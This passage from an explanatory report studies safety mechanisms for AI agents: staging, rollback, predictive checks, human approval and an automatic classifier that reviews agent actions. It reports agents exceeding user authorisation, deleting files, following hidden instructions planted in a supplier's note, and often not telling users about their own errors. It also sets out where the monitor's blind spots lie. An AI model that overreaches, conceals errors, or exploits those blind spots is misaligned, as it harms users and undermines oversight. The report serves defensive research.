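Staging makes the accuracy of a preview much less uncertain, because the harness inspects an actual change in a copy instead of a description of one. Chen and colleagues' Cordon runs file changes and shell commands in a copy of the workspace and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. Before releasing anything, it checks the changes, messages and records together against its policies. If the check fails, it discards the copy and cancels the messages.

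Cordon was tested on 45 workflows, each of which led an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro towards a harmful action, such as changing a sensitive file, leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without a defence, all 45 actions took effect, but Cordon stopped each one before it did. Defences modelled on existing ones, such as filters on tool calls and outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late.

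In one workflow, a cleanup command would have deleted many files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would have permitted this. Cordon ran the command in the copy, detected that the deletions exceeded its limit and discarded the result.

The perfect score shows that staging can enforce known rules, but not how often it would catch an unexpected harm, because the researchers built the workflows around five types of risk that Cordon's rules address. They also compared Cordon with their own versions of the competing defences, not the commercial products.

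Cordon's overhead was moderate. Average time per workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the user approved every request, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the user rejected the risky ones, because those runs ended early. Workflows averaged one approval each when every request was approved. Ordinary work should need fewer, because every workflow in the study contained a risky action. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, task success was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% either way on Terminal-Bench. The study treats the τ-bench difference as normal variation.

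Staging would have suited the inbox incident. The delete tool could have added emails to a list and deleted them only after Yue approved. But staging works poorly when the agent needs the result of an action before it can continue. For example, an agent can't get a reply to an email that is still in the outbox. Cordon also can't stage actions by tools whose effects it can't observe, and it can't undo the release of a message, only record it.

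### Restoring an earlier state

Rollback interrupts the agent least, because no action has to wait for approval. But the harness has to restore everything later work depends on, and removing messages from the conversation doesn't undo a command. If an agent installs a program and the harness rewinds only the conversation, the program is still there. If the sandbox crashes and the harness restores only the conversation, the agent may act as if the program were still installed.

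Wu and colleagues measured the second problem with their checkpoint system, Crab. For each of three agents, they took 100 tasks that the agent could normally solve, crashed the sandbox at a random point, restored it in different ways and replayed the rest of the recorded run. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| What the harness restored | Claude Code, terminal tasks (%) | iFlow, terminal tasks (%) | SWE-agent, code repair (%) |
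|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Conversation and files | 28 | 42 | 100 |
| Conversation, files and running programs (Crab) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Restoring files was enough for code repair, but many terminal tasks also depended on background programs. A replayed agent can't adapt to a damaged environment, so the researchers also ran a live model on 50 terminal tasks. It succeeded in 28% of cases when they restored the conversation alone, and in only 34% when they restored the files as well.

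Crab kept its overhead low by saving only what had changed. Between 70% and 87% of steps changed nothing that needed saving, and tasks that crashed and recovered took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones. The test covered recovery from crashes rather than from rule violations, but undoing a harmful command requires the same kind of restoration.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent itself choose when to go back. When it gets stuck, it selects an earlier checkpoint and writes notes on what went wrong. The harness restores the files and the conversation from that point and adds the notes. These are GPT-5.4's results on 82 long engineering tasks:

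| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2 |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9 |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9 |
| Without the notes | 51.2 |

Rewinding the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent's memory no longer matched its environment. The full system's advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks also gave the agent feedback that few real tasks provide, because an automatic check described the first unmet requirement after each failed attempt.

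One task shows how rewinding can undo a constraint violation. The agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately damaged ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. Without rewinding, the agent created new damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before it built the catalogue, kept its finished repairs to the library and used the correct setting.

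Rewinding also changes which rules are in the agent's context. Rewinding to a point before a compaction can recover a rule that the summary dropped, but rewinding to a point before the user stated a rule removes it. AgentRewind carries forward only the agent's own notes, which might not include the rule, so a harness should add its pinned rules again after every rollback. A rollback also should not rewind the count of used approvals that Shah and Kathrotia propose.

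The newest checkpoint isn't always the right one to restore. According to *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a technically consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. To choose the right checkpoint, someone has to notice the mistake and work out when it happened, and agents are bad at this.

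Dokme and colleagues placed 12 models in 129 situations just after an agent had made an error. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, finished the task without damaging anything else and, in the customer-service tasks, told the user. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and 27% with repair instructions. Some errors could not be fixed, but even when a fix was known to exist, the best model's rate with instructions was only 54%. In a set of tasks with everyday apps, the models restored a deleted record in 2 of 60 runs, even though they had instructions and a fix was known to exist.

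Most models also said nothing about the error. Without repair instructions, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about it in 74% of customer-service runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and most runs started from another model's error, so the best current agents may do better with their own mistakes. Still, a rollback system that waits for the agent to report a problem will miss many errors. Checking for task success would also miss many, since 40 of the 84 successful runs in the everyday apps left the original error in place.

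The server that runs the model may retain traces of rejected work even after the files and conversation are correctly restored. Servers often store the results of processing earlier text, known as the KV cache, to avoid repeating the computation. If an application removes the rejected work from the conversation but continues the same cached session, that work can still influence the model.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with seven open models. During the rejected work, the model read text naming an unauthorised recipient for a sensitive document. The application then deleted that text and asked the model to deliver the document. In 25 of 63 cases, the model sent it to the unauthorised recipient, although the name no longer appeared in the request. This never happened when the application rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation.

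The 63 cases consist of nine variations for each model. Two models failed every time and three never did, so 25 in 63 isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. It affects only applications that keep a cached session after a rollback. Caches that compare the stored text with each new request are safe. Affected applications should rebuild the cache at every rollback, although this slows them somewhat.

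### Actions on websites and in messages

An agent that uses someone else's website usually can't copy the site, run the action in test mode or restore an earlier state. Once it has submitted a form or sent a message, its operator no longer controls the consequences. Shah and Kathrotia therefore describe prediction as the usual substitute. For example, *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes an agent that has a model predict the next page before clicking "Purchase". If the predicted page shows an unintended charge, the agent can revise its plan.

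Prediction can also cover a whole sequence of actions. In *Gecko* (2026), a model simulates the real tools' responses, so the agent can test and correct a plan before taking any real action. This can expose a badly formed request or a missing step, but it can't reveal a fact that exists only in the real system, such as a new cancellation fee.

In the available tests, models have not predicted outcomes accurately enough to rely on prediction alone. *WebGuard* (2025) found that leading models correctly predicted the outcomes of web actions less than 60% of the time and recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions. If a preview missed 40% of mistakes instead of 20%, the expected cost of the confidential email in the earlier example would rise from $101 to $201. Those models date from mid-2025, and current ones probably predict better.

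*SafePred* (2026) finds that guardrails which predict future states recognise long-term risks better than those which only react to the present, but that predictive guardrails depend on the model's reasoning and on a well-written safety policy. An agent can also predict a risk correctly and take it anyway, as the reservation case showed.

*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) examines actions that fit the user's request but have an unauthorised consequence because of the page's current state. A "Continue" button that is harmless on most pages might start a subscription if the site has ticked a box in advance. The paper cites a test in which six web agents were deceived by individual deceptive designs 41% of the time on average. The paper's own system, Veer, changes the risky setting first and checks that the page has changed before continuing the task. In the subscription example, it would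 untick the box before clicking the button, which is safer than predicting what the click will do.

Some services have a form of staging built in. An email program can save a draft, and an online shop usually shows the basket and total price before the buyer confirms. A developer can let the agent fill in the draft or basket but withhold the tool that sends the message or places the order. A person then sees the real recipients or price and takes the last step.

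## Human approval and automatic review of risky actions

An approval checkpoint stops the agent until a person permits its next action. The harness enforces the stop, so the agent can't get past it by forgetting a rule or arguing for an exception, as the Tokyo agent did. The protection then depends on the reviewer, and in the largest test so far, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Some harnesses therefore use a second model to review the agent's actions, and they ask a person only when that model keeps rejecting them.

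Approval can fail at several points. The harness may never send the harmful action for review. The reviewer may not understand what the action will do, or may stop reading carefully after many requests. After approval, the harness may apply the approval to a different action, or to the same action twice.

### Actions, plans and irreversible steps

Suppose an agent has gone through an inbox and wants to delete 400 emails. The harness could ask for approval of:

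- *Every action*: the user approves each deletion separately, which takes 400 decisions.
- *A whole plan*: the agent lists the emails, and the user approves the list once.
- *Irreversible actions only*: the agent moves emails to the bin without asking, and the user approves only the emptying of the bin.

Approving every action gives the user the most control in principle, but each request shows only one action, such as sending an email, and not the pattern across actions. A plan shows the pattern, but the user approves it before the agent has run into any surprises. According to *permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan also chooses whether to review each edit or leave the rest to an automatic reviewer. A user who chooses the automatic reviewer may therefore approve nothing after the plan.

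People seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans. This contrast probably overstates the safety benefit of having users review plans. Most individual requests are for routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, and users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they noticed a danger.

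People have far fewer decisions to make if the agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, rather than before every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, and Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 calls would need about eight approvals. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would need many more, because a sent email can't be undone.

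The harness also has to recognise which actions to refer for review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model read the descriptions of 120 tools and label what each could do, such as delete, send or spend. Yan then used the labels to simulate a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. The set included many deliberately difficult tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower.

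### What the reviewer sees

Most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That can be too little information even for an expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation command but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests contributed to the damage in 31 of the 290 reports. Since the analysis covers only cases that ended in damage, it can't show how often such requests mislead people.

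A reviewer may miss a violation even when the next action is described precisely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. To spot the violation, the reviewer has to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier and remember the user's original instruction.

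Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time per decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
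| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Volunteer reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests, but took longer, when the rule and the log were added to the details. Stating the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the log version, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two versions.

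These figures may overstate how well human reviewers perform. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious, and each volunteer made at most 12 decisions after the practice rounds. The consequence statements were also correct by design. In a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and reviewers are not shown violations that the monitor misses.

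### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

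The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, from which the other numbers in this table follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
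| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The decline among testers fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention the more requests they answer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who answered 50 or more requests may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on.

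Low stakes probably explain part of the gap of 75 percentage points. The testers were not in their own codebases and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the environment. A developer might read more carefully when a month of their own work is at risk, but ownership would have to make an enormous difference to close the whole gap. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often either reviewer would block a harmless one.

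The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the two groups did different kinds of work, or if the systems flagged them for different reasons, the gap may have little to do with how the actions were reviewed.

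Without automatic review, users often don't review actions carefully themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Automatic approval also contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode reviews each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents along with the details of what the reviewer receives:

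1. The harness applies any rules that the user or an administrator has set. A deny rule blocks the action in every mode.
2. Read-only actions and some other routine work go ahead without further review.
3. A separate model, the classifier, makes a quick yes-or-no decision about the rest, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision.
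5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach.

The two-stage check in steps 3 and 4 comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. The article explains that it doesn't receive the agent's explanations because the reasoning that led the agent to make an exception could also persuade the classifier to allow it. Withholding the results of the tool calls protects the classifier from hostile text in files and web pages, but also leaves it without some relevant facts.

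This design protects better against an agent overriding an instruction than against the instruction being deleted from its context. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats that as a reason to block deployment, even if the agent believes the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check instead of storing the instruction, so if compaction removes the user's message, the agent and the classifier can lose the rule at the same time. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

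Control returns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then asks for approval as usual, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. Auto mode also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but it gives the user fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood a rule.

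When Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, though Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How often the automatic reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

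The written reasoning keeps the rate of false alarms low but also causes many of the misses. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, about 20 times as many as the full process. A developer who cared only about safety could use the quick check by itself and accept the interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code, which the request doesn't cover. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

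In an independent test focused on such cases, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software deployment. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent could touch or how risky the work was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

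| Test of auto mode | Unsafe or unauthorised actions missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulated data leaks | 5.7 |
| Simulated attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7 |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11.0 |
| Real overreach by agents | 17 |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0 |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't regard the results as contradictory. Their benchmark consists of the cases that are hardest to judge, while ordinary work includes many easy ones. Part of the 81% arose because the classifier reviewed only 160 of the 253 actions. Among those 160, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Because it made both kinds of error, the problem was difficulty telling what the user had permitted, not just leniency.

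The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with simulated dangerous actions, and improvements based on the results cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Those actions were more malicious than anything the agent would normally attempt, so the lower miss rate is not evidence that the classifier has become better at interpreting vague permissions. Interpreting them might be harder in a long run, since the user's messages may come to include several partial approvals and changes of mind.

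### A run of 1,000 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 990 are acceptable and ten go beyond what the user wanted. These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that every call reaches the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Wrongful stops | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, at Anthropic's rates | 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4 | 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 |
| Classifier, at the rates for ambiguous tasks | 990 × 0.319 ≈ 316 | 10 × 0.703 ≈ 7 |
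| Person, at the testers' rate | Not measured | 10 × 0.864 ≈ 8.6 |

At Anthropic's rates, the expected number of misses is between about 0.8 and 3, a wide range because the miss rate comes from only 52 cases. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. The classifier would block around 12 calls in total, under the limit of 20, so the run could finish without involving the user. At the rates for ambiguous tasks, the run would reach that limit at least 15 times, and the agent could hardly work alone.

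A developer might hope to improve on this by having a person review everything that the classifier allows. Multiplying the two miss rates would then suggest that 0.17 × 0.864, or 14.7%, of the bad actions get through. That is correct only if the person is as likely to catch an action that the classifier missed as any other. The right formula is:

chance that both miss = chance that the classifier misses × chance that the person misses what the classifier missed

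The 1,053 testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. There were 116 of these, and the testers would have caught 13.6% of them, or about 16, if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. They caught six. Both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands (10.4%), compared with the 9.5% expected from independent errors. The gap is small here only because the testers caught so few commands overall. Two better reviewers who each missed 17% would together miss 2.9% if their errors were independent, but 17% if they always missed the same actions.

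Human and model reviewers will probably make some of the same mistakes. A vague request can mislead both, and both can overlook a rule that is no longer in view. A person who knows that a model has already approved an action may also check it less closely. The testers had no opportunity to do this.

### Asking people less often

If fatigue were the main problem, people should judge better when they get fewer requests. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model screened the actions and referred ten of them. Members of the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before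 the day began.

| | Every action | Model screens | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Overreaching actions blocked overall (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Total time (s), including setting rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People were no more careful when they received fewer requests. The screening model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. The agent still completed nearly all of the required work in each group.

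The experiment doesn't rule out fatigue in long sessions, because even the group that approved everything answered only 18 requests. Many of the overreaching actions were also mild. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have liked the idea. Sandboxing and screening can reduce the number of requests, but developers shouldn't assume that people will judge the remaining ones well.

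The group with its own rules did worst, mainly because most of those rules left the decision to a later approval request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups did. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, so a firm ban is safer than another request for an action that should not happen.

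Experienced users tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

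Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and that laws requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The testers' performance supports the point about approval. The case for watching is weaker, since experienced users may interrupt more often only because they set harder tasks. Interrupting also comes too late to stop a fast, destructive action, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

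Agents sometimes stop on their own to check with the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Such stops can catch misunderstandings that no fixed checkpoint covers, but an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to ask about it.

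### One approval, several executions

An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the recipient of a payment after the user approves it, the harness should request approval again. The same applies to permission a user gives in conversation. Anthropic's auto mode requires the user to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers that action once.

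Even an exact approval can lead to more than the user agreed to, because agents retry. Suppose a user approves a transfer of $500. The bank carries it out, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes that the transfer failed and requests it again. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested how often this happens, using models from three families and 282 high-risk actions. After the agent's first attempt, they made the outcome uncertain in one of four ways. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again:

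| What happened after the first attempt | Agent proposed the action again (%) |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58.0 |
| The request timed out | 46.0 |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0 |
| The agent restarted or delegated the task | 24.0 |

The overall figure shows that agents are likely to repeat an action when its result is unclear, and a long run leaves more time for a timeout or crash to occur. The figure isn't an estimate for everyday use, where most actions return a clear result.

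A common protection is to turn each approval into a token, a digital permit that works only once. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this stopped the agent from reusing an old token but not from getting a new one for the same approval. A permanent record of the approval itself solved this problem. The record states the exact action, the user's confirmation and how many times the action may run. When the agent asks again, the harness finds the record and doesn't create a second permission. Xu and colleagues tested this approach with an ordinary database on a server and with their own more elaborate system, and neither allowed a duplicate in any test. The more elaborate system added about a millisecond per action.

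The harness has to match requests that mean the same thing even if the agent words them differently. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests mistaken for new ones from 13.9% to 0.9%. The record also has to survive a rollback, as do the approval counts that Shah and Kathrotia propose.

Preventing duplicate actions also depends on the receiving service. If the harness crashes after sending a payment but before recording the result, it can safely resend the request only if the bank recognises the repeated reference number and returns the earlier result. If the bank doesn't do this, the record still limits how many actions the harness authorises, but the payment can go out twice. In that case, the harness should check what happened to the first attempt before sending another.
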